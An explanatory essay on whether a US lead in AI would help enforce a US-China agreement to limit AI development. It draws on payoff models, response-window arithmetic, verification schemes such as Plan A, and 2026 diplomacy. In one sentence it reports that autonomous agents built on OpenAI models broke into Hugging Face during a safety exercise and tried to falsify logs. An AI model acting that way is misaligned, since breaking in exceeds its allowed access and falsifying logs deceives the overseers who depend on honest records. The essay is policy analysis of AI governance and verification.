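# Does a lead in AI make an international agreement easier to enforce?

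## The enforcement problem and what a lead is meant to solve

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments would promise to limit how fast or how far they develop it. No such agreement exists yet. Any serious one would need the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI systems, and China, whose companies come next. The two are rivals, and each has reason to fear that the other would sign, keep developing AI in secret and end up ahead.

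Some people think this fear shrinks if one country is far ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, to give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability. Qian quotes that line in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports hearing a similar argument on a trip to Washington, that tighter controls on exports to China would extend the US lead and make slowing down feel safer. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

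Amodei's remark is about democracies slowing down while China does not. Applying it to a treaty takes an extra step, because a treaty also binds China and someone has to enforce it.

### No court above the parties

A court can enforce a contract against a firm that breaks it, but states have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement of its judgments in the UN Security Council. So an agreement between them lasts only as long as each government thinks it is better off keeping it than breaking it.

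Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the think tank RAND, set out the difficulty in a payoff table in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that skimps on safety. The country that gets there first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, which is smaller than A if coming first is an advantage. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If one or both accelerate, both countries lose c, which represents the shared danger of accidents, misuse or war.

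Some invented numbers make the structure visible. Let A be 10, B be 2, c be 1 and x be 0.2. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6 each | 2.6 for Country 1, 7.4 for Country 2 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7.4 for Country 1, 2.6 for Country 2 | 5 each |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint (6) to a race (5). But each does best by accelerating while the other waits (7.4), and a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, since it then gets 5 instead of 2.6. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. It arises whenever the expected gain from jumping ahead, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than the added danger, c.

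If governments come to believe that the danger is greater, and c rises to 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.4, which is less than the 6 it would get if it held back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because a country that holds back alone gets only 0.6, compared with 3 if it joins the race. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Neither side gains by cheating on mutual restraint, but each still needs good grounds for believing that the other is holding back.

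In the harder case, where a country gains by cheating, enforcement has to lower the payoff from cheating, which is 7.4. If the other country notices and speeds up in time, the cheat ends up near the racing payoff of 5, which is worse than the 6 it would have got by complying. If the response comes too late, the cheat still gets 7.4.

Ordinary rivals can also rely on the threat of punishment in later rounds. If they face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round, each may hold back for fear that one betrayal will end cooperation for good. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI weakens this threat because it arrives once and ends the game, after which a cheat can't be punished. In their formula, all future rounds together have a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a given round passes without AGI. They count as much as nine rounds if p is 0.9, but only one if p is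 0.5. As p approaches zero, future rounds stop mattering and only the payoffs in the one-shot table remain.

The two countries in this table are identical and start level, so neither has a lead. The table can show why an agreement needs a timely response, but not whether being ahead helps a country respond in time.

### What has to happen after a breakout begins

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond what the agreement allows. Four steps come between its start and any useful response, and each takes time.

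Enforcement requires detecting violations, and what that involves depends on the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses Plan A as a test case. Under this proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs could take place only in audited clusters. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand, and concludes that hiding an unapproved training run from them would be extremely difficult. That seems plausible for sites the inspectors know about, but intelligence agencies would have to find any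 undeclared data centres.

The parties must then judge whether what they have found is really a violation. It could be a clerical error, a company acting without its government's knowledge, or software doing something that nobody ordered. The last possibility is no longer far-fetched. According to a Reuters report carried by the American broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to falsify the logs. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to convince the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Evidence of a forbidden training run could be just as ambiguous.

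Next, a government has to decide whether to act. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in 1961 when he asked what comes after detection. The decision is unpleasant even when the evidence is good. Resuming development in response would bring back the danger that the government signed the agreement to avoid. In Gan's model, a government resumes development only when recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk, and Gan assumes payoffs that make it worthwhile.

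The last step is the response, which takes time to have an effect. For example, a laboratory that has paused for two years needs more than a week to return to full speed.

The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response comes too late. Detection, judgement and decision all have to fit inside it. Suppose a cheat would need 12 months to draw level and a response takes 4 months to bite. The window is then 8 months. If inspectors need 5 months to notice, analysts 2 to be sure and leaders 2 to make up their minds, the reply starts a month late, although every step worked as designed. (These figures are invented too.)

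### What a lead is supposed to buy

A country's lead is the number of months since it first reached the capability that the follower has now. It describes past progress, when both countries were advancing. Under a pause, the catch-up time matters more, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. A country that is six months ahead does not necessarily have six months before the follower catches up.

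The length of a lead can differ a lot from the time a follower needs to catch up once the leader halts. Part of a follower's progress is diffusion, which means progress it gets from the leader's work through publications, copied model outputs, hired staff or theft. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower slows as it gets close. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan borrowed both figures from the AI Futures Project as illustrations, so they are not measurements of China. By Gan's calculation, the same follower, still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months.

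The claim under test is that a longer lead helps the leader enforce an agreement limiting AI development. The reasoning is that a follower that breaks out needs longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to detect the breakout, judge it, decide and respond.

That sentence applies only to a cheating follower and a vigilant leader that have both already signed an agreement, though people often read it more broadly. Three issues tend to get merged here, and a lead could help with one while making another worse.

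For an agreement to be signed, both sides have to want it. In Gan's model, both countries must gain from it by at least as much as the monitoring costs. A lead may make the leader readier to talk but the follower less ready to freeze things as they are. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI, though Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

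The central claim is that a lead keeps the follower compliant. Whether this is true depends on how long the follower would take to catch up, and on whether the leader would really use the months that the lead provides.

**Does anything keep the leader compliant?** A leader that breaks out has no one to catch up with. It starts at the frontier and extends its lead, and a follower that is already behind is badly placed to respond by speeding up. Gan derives the window for a follower's breakout from the catch-up time, but assumes a 12-month window for a leader's breakout.

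The payoff table also suggests that a lead makes cheating less attractive to the leader and more attractive to the follower. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of being first if both hold back. Cheating can then add at most 20 percentage points to its chances, while the follower, starting from 20%, could add up to 80. These are upper limits, though. A follower far behind may be unable to gain much by cheating, and a leader that expects no punishment may cheat even for a small gain.

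### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on AI development. They have held a series of talks and made a few promises.

Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) recounts that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, they set up a formal dialogue and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the two sides would share practices for testing advanced models before release.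 ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement involves no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved in the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more loosely that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained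 how anyone would monitor compliance. So even the detection step is missing, and the understanding covers only how armies use AI, not its development.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them. Days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration is also working to stay ahead of China while the two countries talk. It tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

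The mood has improved since then, but the substance has not. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wants "strategic stability" with China and is not trying to strangle it (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days.

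## The case that a lead makes a treaty enforceable

Most people who want a long American lead in AI want it for reasons that have little to do with treaties. They want the United States to have better weapons than China, or to write the rules, or to have spare time to make its own systems safe. The idea that a lead would also help to enforce an agreement tends to get a sentence or two, without the steps in between. Filling in the steps gives four mechanisms:

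- The leader has time to respond before a violator overtakes it.
- The leader can credibly threaten to resume development and outcompete the violator, so cheating doesn't pay.
- The leader has more to offer the follower for joining, and more to withhold if it refuses or cheats.
- The leader can tolerate imperfect verification, because a small violation doesn't change which country is ahead.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A government might have a year to respond but not want to restart a programme it considers dangerous.

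### The offer from strength

Two essays from 2024 contain early versions of the idea. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the hope of a safety treaty between close rivals as fanciful. He argued that if a few months' advantage could decide who dominates the world, each side would be too tempted to break out of the treaty and too afraid that the other would. He compared this to nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could make deep cuts because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would still face devastating retaliation. If every country had disarmed completely, one that secretly rebuilt a small arsenal could have dominated the rest.

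He proposed that the United States first get far ahead, then offer China a deal once a decisive American win was clearly coming. The United States would leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He expected China to agree because it would know it could not win.

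Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a few months later, proposes a similar plan involving more countries. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear, if temporary, advantage by securing its own supply of chips and slowing its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of AI's benefits. More countries would join until the remaining opponents were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

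In both essays, the follower signs because it has in effect already lost. That explains why it might agree, but not what would happen if it later cheated. The nuclear comparison doesn't explain this either. The arsenals Aschenbrenner described were stable because both sides could still retaliate, not because one side had more weapons.

### What Amodei and Anthropic say about treaties

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

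The lead's main purpose in this plan is to let democracies slow down on their own, without a treaty. In *The Race to What?*, a critical reply, Bauschard (2026) reports Amodei's reasoning that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing any more would let those projects pull ahead.

Amodei also argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on limits if the United States first spent three to five years pulling further ahead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and compulsory testing of powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

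If the leading country slows down alone, it uses up some of the lead it would have when negotiating later. If the United States is 12 months ahead and uses six of those months to slow down alone, it enters any later agreement with a six-month lead. When both countries slow down together, the follower gets no closer.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could bring "even an extra year or two" for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog report on his November essay, says he wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, slowing down within the lead would provide at most about a year, and possibly less. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too.

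Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, complains that the essay rarely mentions international coordination.

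Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), links a lead to cooperation more directly. It argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It claims that the prospects for productive engagement with China on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". In the more hopeful of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States gains leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper also argues that in a neck-and-neck race, governments could become reluctant to require safety measures for fear of falling behind.

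Most of the paper, though, is about winning in chips, market share and cyber power, and about whose values shape the technology. It describes an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression, not to treaty violations. It doesn't discuss inspections, violations or penalties. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but such talks wouldn't oblige both governments to hold back, as a treaty would. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that a lead makes a treaty enforceable is adding an argument that it doesn't make.

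The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends extending the American lead, both to gain time for managing risks and to increase leverage in international negotiations (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). It also recommends faster work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. Its full report urges Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The longer lead and better verification are separate recommendations, and the institute does not present the lead as a substitute for verification.

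### Time to respond before being overtaken

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to stop advancing their most capable AI, and China starts a hidden project that moves as fast as its laboratories did before the agreement. American intelligence finds the project after four months. Judging the evidence, choosing a response and carrying it out take another two months. For simplicity, assume the time China needs to catch up equals the American lead, although in practice the two can differ.

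With a three-month lead, China's hidden project catches up with the United States at the end of the third month, before anyone has found it. By the time the American response takes effect, at the end of the sixth month, China is three months ahead. With a twelve-month lead, China is still eight months behind when the United States finds the project, and six months behind when the response takes effect. The United States finds the project and responds equally quickly in both cases, so the difference is due to the larger initial lead.

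The time budget is a single subtraction:

**Spare time = lead − (time to detect + time to respond)**

That gives 3 − 6 = −3 months in the first case and 12 − 6 = 6 months in the second.

In this calculation, detecting the project a month sooner helps as much as a month of extra lead. If inspectors found the project after one month and the response took another, even a three-month lead would leave a month to spare. The calculation therefore supports the case for good inspectors as strongly as the case for a long lead.

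A timely response doesn't restore the original position, either. If the United States resumes development at the end of the sixth month and both countries then advance at the same speed, the gap stays at six months instead of returning to twelve. If they restored the agreement and China cheated in the same way again, it would catch up. A twelve-month lead is therefore enough for one such violation but not two, unless the response also takes away what China gained by cheating.

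### A credible threat to resume

The leader's threat to restart development is meant to deter cheating. If the leader would restart and stay ahead, a violator would end up in a race it was already losing. A follower that expects the leader to restart can't count on the high payoff that a lone cheat gets in Abraham and colleagues' table.

A lead makes this threat more believable in one way, because a country that expects to win a resumed race has less to fear from restarting it than a country that might lose. The follower also has less to gain from cheating, since a hidden project that finishes second would cost a great deal of money and destroy the agreement for very little benefit. But a lead does not reduce the danger that made the leader sign, so the follower might doubt that the leader would carry out the threat.

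The leader also needs a legal way out of the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system. A country outside the agreement then acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of this kind so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the data centre was ready.

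Finke's scenario concerns an outsider, not a cheating member. In the agreement the paper describes, the main penalty for a violation is a damaged reputation, and Finke doesn't rely on the leader's threat to keep members honest. Still, the notice period shows how much of a lead legal procedure can use up. If the United States in the invented example had to give four months' notice before a two-month restart, its response would take effect at the end of the tenth month, leaving only two months of a twelve-month lead.

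Lifland would use the threat differently. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A lead makes pausing first less risky, because China could advance for a while before the United States lost its position. Lifland thinks a lead can't do much more than that, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that.

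### Bargaining power to bring the follower in

A threat to leave an agreement is useless if the follower never joins it. Proposals for strategic benefit-sharing would have the United States offer some of what its AI produces in exchange for restraint. It could provide money, monitored access to its best models, defensive technology, security guarantees or a say in how the most advanced systems are used. Cullen O'Keefe's proposal *Chips for Peace*, for example, would compensate coalition members for the burdens of safety regulation. A leader has more to give because its models can do things that the follower's cannot. With a long enough lead, it could share a model one generation behind its best that is still better than the follower's own.

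Access to AI through American servers looks well suited to enforcement, since the United States could cut it off as soon as it found a violation. But that also makes access a poor trade for China, which would be giving up its own AI programme for a service that its rival could cancel. China would probably want something harder to take back, such as the model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or a veto over important decisions. Such concessions would give China real power and could shorten the American lead.

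Benefits can backfire in other ways too. A follower that expects benefits for slowing down has a reason to speed up first, so that it has more to give up in the deal. And a leader far enough ahead to be safe from any retaliation could break its promise to share. China might expect this and refuse the deal.

The leader can also bargain with what it withholds. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai says that in return for cooperation on AI, China would like the United States to lift export controls and take Chinese organisations off its trade blacklists. So the controls do seem to be useful in a negotiation. But Amodei and Anthropic want to keep or tighten these same controls to preserve the lead. If a concession on chips cut the lead in the invented example from twelve months to six, the spare time would fall from six months to zero. If the controls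 stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to comply. "Holding the line" on chips is therefore a different policy from using them as leverage, and a government that wants both has to decide which controls it would trade away.

China can also withhold supplies. According to the report NDTV carried, Xi has used rare earths, which go into precision-guided missiles and drones, to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who points out that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. A lead in AI models gives the United States one of several sources of leverage in a negotiation.

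If Chris McGuire is right that China still believes it can catch up, signing an agreement now would mean giving up that chance. Supporters of a long lead can reply that the lead should then be longer, so that China stops expecting to win and accepts terms, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. That reply is coherent, but it implies that a modest lead may discourage a follower from signing without being long enough to make it give up. A lead would then help only beyond some threshold, which nobody Qian asked could specify.

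### Room for imperfect verification

Inspectors will miss things. With a long lead, they can miss more before it matters, especially if the hidden project is small and advances slowly. The time a project needs to draw level is the lead divided by its speed, so a project that moves at half the normal pace takes twice as long. Subtracting two months for the response gives the latest point at which the leader can discover the project and still act before it draws level:

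| Speed of the hidden project | With a three-month lead | With a twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 1 month | 10 months |
| Half the normal pace | 4 months | 22 months |
| A quarter of the normal pace | 10 months | 46 months |

A leader that is three months ahead needs inspectors who can find a full-speed project within a month. A leader that is twelve months ahead can manage with much less capable inspectors, and could tolerate a quarter-speed project going unnoticed for almost four years. That might allow a treaty with less intrusive inspections, which both governments would find easier to accept. Of the four mechanisms, this one seems to depend most directly on the size of the lead.

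Finke makes a similar point about how an agreement should end. A limit could expire on a fixed date, which anyone can check but which doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Or it could expire when experts judge that safety research has advanced far enough, which is more relevant but much easier to dispute. Finke assumes an American lead of around seven months and thinks a larger one would allow a more accurate test, even if it were harder to verify, provided the leader cares most about reducing risk. Presumably a leader with time to spare can tolerate a dispute over whether the experts are right. Finke doesn't develop the idea further, and it concerns when to lift the limits, not whether anyone is breaking them.

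The table also depends on knowing how fast a hidden project could go. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, raises this problem for Amodei's speed limit, which he modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering customers' questions. If inspectors can't measure the pace of self-improvement, they can't tell a quarter-speed project from one that is about to overtake the leader. A project whose AI speeds up its own research might start in the bottom row of the table and finish above the top one.

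A violation can also do harm without changing the overall ranking. Bauschard points out that one country can lead on model benchmarks while another leads in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence, and that what matters is a concrete difference in what one side can do to the other. A follower a year behind overall might use a small hidden project to build a cyber weapon that the leader couldn't stop.

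### What the case assumes

For a lead to make a treaty enforceable in these ways, most of the following would have to be true:

1. The follower signs, even though the agreement may keep it in second place.
2. The lead is long when the agreement starts, and copying, theft or concessions on chips don't wear it away afterwards.
3. The follower's catch-up time is at least roughly as long as the lead.
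4. A hidden project can't go much faster than the follower's laboratories did in the open.
5. The leader finds the project, and is sure enough of what it has found to act, within months.
6. The leader has kept the staff, chips and legal freedom it needs to restart quickly.
7. The leader's government would really resume development or impose some other penalty, and the follower believes this.
8. The response removes the violator's gain, or at least stops it from cheating again.
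9. Small violations don't produce a narrow but dangerous capability that outweighs the overall gap.
10. The leader keeps the agreement too. All four mechanisms restrain the follower, and none of them gives the follower a way to restrain the leader.

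## The case that near parity makes a treaty hold better

China would have to sign the agreement too, but the four mechanisms above work only in Washington's favour. Some people argue from this imbalance that a treaty would hold better between near equals. They say the follower won't sign a deal that keeps it in second place, and that the leader's promises are hard to trust because nobody can punish it for breaking them. They also say that a country working to extend its lead seems to be preparing to dominate the others, which gives them a reason to race or attack before it succeeds.

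Near parity here means a lead too short for either country to count on staying first.

### Permanent second place

Abraham and colleagues' payoff table can show what the follower might object to. The invented values are the same as before (10 for coming first, 2 for coming second and a loss of 1 for each country if either races), but the leader now has an 80% chance of coming first. In an open race, the leader can expect 7.4 and the follower 2.6. If a treaty slows both countries without changing those odds, the leader can expect 8.4 and the follower 3.6.

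So the follower gains from the treaty even though it stays behind. It may still refuse because it thinks it can catch up. If it estimates its chance of winning a race at 40%, racing is worth 4.2 to it, and a treaty that holds it at 20% is a bad deal. It may also refuse because it expects the leader to offer better terms later.

The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this kind of holding out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He divides cooperation into two stages. Governments first bargain over the terms, and each can hold out in the hope that the other gives way, though the delay hurts both. Then they have to keep to what they agreed, which works if each cares enough about losing the other's cooperation later. Caring more about the future makes an agreement easier to keep but can make it harder to reach, because better terms will bring benefits for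 longer and so are worth a longer wait.

Fearon was writing about cooperation in general, and his argument doesn't require one side to be ahead. Applied to AI, it suggests that good enforcement makes a treaty harder to agree on. A follower might accept second place in a treaty that will probably collapse in 18 months. But if the treaty would work for 20 years, the follower would be in second place for that long, so it has good reason to hold out for better terms.

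Chinese officials have publicly objected to a few countries dominating AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These statements mostly concern access to technology, and China also addresses them to developing countries, so they reveal little about the terms Beijing would accept in private. But they are consistent with Jiang Tianjiao's view that China would want an end to export controls in return for cooperation.

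### The leader's own promise

Even if a treaty offers the follower good terms, the follower has to believe that the leader will keep them. If the leader breaks them, the follower can do little to punish it by speeding up its own AI development, because it is starting from behind.

Robert Powell described a more general version of this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two rivals can fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting, because one expects to be much stronger later and can't credibly promise not to use that strength.

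Suppose two countries have 100 to divide every year for ten years. If they fight in the first year, the weaker one has a 40% chance of winning everything, and the fighting destroys a fifth of the total. Fighting is then worth 320 to the weaker country and 480 to the stronger. A promise of 40 a year to the weaker country would be better for both, at 400 and 600. But suppose the weaker country's chances will drop to 5% after the first year. From then on it could expect only 4 a year from fighting, so the stronger country has no reason to pay it more than that. Even if the stronger country hands over the whole 100 in the first year, the weaker one ends up with 136 over the decade. It does better by fighting at once. (If its chances stayed at 40%, it could hold out for at least 32 a year throughout, and would gain nothing by fighting.)

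The shift in power causes the trouble in this example. That trouble arises if the leader could restart development and pull away, but not if it stays exactly twelve months ahead under a well-monitored pause. In AI, a leader might pull away fast. The blog Planned Obsolescence notes that if capabilities climb steeply enough, a small initial lead can quickly become an overwhelming one.

This is a problem for offers made from a position of strength, such as Aschenbrenner's, because China could not make the United States keep its promises once the United States had superintelligence. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes a related essay that says "a rising state cannot bind its future self". The essay suggests that powerful AI systems could one day enforce such promises, but the reviewer expects them to be too weak for that when a treaty has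 to start.

Either of two equally advanced countries could still break the agreement and try to pull ahead, but the other would have a usable response. If the United States broke the agreement and China noticed quickly, China could speed up from the same starting point.

### How a rival sees the pursuit of a lead

A country that wants a longer lead before it negotiates needs years to build one. Amodei suggested three to five years. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what rivals would do during that time.

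Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They don't defend either one, but they argue that anyone who holds both should expect the race to end badly.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent. China and Russia would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, and they would have to stop it before it was complete, because they couldn't stop it afterwards. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, might look less dangerous to them than waiting.

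Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, suggests in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that China and Russia could fear that the United States would use superintelligence to undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or start revolutions. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates have said things that would feed this fear, including Amodei's call for "robust military superiority".

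Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without running a serious risk of war. First, its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are informed. Second, the project might stay secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Third, the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, which requires the race to be close. A lead large enough to make an American victory certain would therefore also give China the most reason to attack.

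Near parity reduces that motive, but by itself it leaves both countries racing. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of the race gives both a reason to stop. A state could lose control of its superintelligence, and even an obedient superintelligence could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. If both governments understand this, each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is the same situation as Abraham and colleagues' coordination game.

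All of this follows from the two assumptions, and the first could easily be wrong. If AI improves armies gradually, rivals can keep up and have no reason to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. Their argument therefore counts against Aschenbrenner's plan much more than against a modest lead in commercial models. They also want countries to avoid attacking each other's projects, whereas some strategists would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

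### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the fullest design for a treaty without a dominant country. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the method as slower research, more transparency from laboratories and a wider spread of power across companies and countries.

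Under the agreement, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could check that every new chip goes to a licensed customer. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. The chips would then move to licensed data centres, where each country could send auditors to the other's facilities and install monitoring equipment there. That equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

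The hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The next part of the scenario is total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence explains that everyone could see anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and outsiders could even run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay private. The blog's author, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes having to justify each question to AI companies in advance and then wait months while they decided what to redact. With full transparency, anyone could look and see whether a laboratory was following a rule. Researchers at competing companies, who know the subject and have every reason to complain,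 would do much of the checking.

Transparency also reduces the lead. If American laboratories publish their methods, Chinese laboratories can use them, and a limit on the pace of research gives them time to catch up. Kokotajlo treats a smaller lead as an aim of the plan, because he doesn't want a few companies or one president to control the most capable AI. Both countries would work under the same ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

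Plan A's last component covers what happens if the agreement collapses after several years. By then the world might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as when the agreement began, so a new race would go much faster than the one it had prevented. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could hold kill switches for its rival's new data centres. Or the United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking its rival's territory.

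The design addresses each of the three arguments for parity. China gets what Astral Codex Ten calls an "enforced tie", which is better than losing. China can also punish a violation while it is behind, because using a kill switch doesn't require catching up. And neither country is on course to dominate the other.

But the kill switch would threaten a leader twelve months ahead just as it would threaten an equal. Plan A is a case partly for parity and partly for hostages, meaning valuable things that each side lets the other destroy. If the plan worked, it would be hard to tell whether parity or the hostages had made it work.

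If the agreement failed and both sides destroyed their new compute, the United States would have roughly its old stock of chips but not its old lead in methods, because published algorithms can't be made secret again.

80,000 Hours reports that the plan's supporters give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He told Lawfare that he now thinks serious regulation at home would make the deal more likely. He also expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China, because he thinks China's progress largely depends on American progress.

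### What Washington would have to give up

Supporters of these agreements are mostly open about the drawbacks. Planned Obsolescence says total research transparency would require the United States to give up a "huge chunk" of its lead over China and force some of the world's most powerful companies to more or less wipe out their own intellectual property. It says the limits on compute would probably shrink the lead further. A draft international agreement from November 2025, which aims to prevent a race to superintelligence, lists the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks, along with leaks of sensitive information through verification. Its drafters accept these drawbacks because they think racing would be worse.

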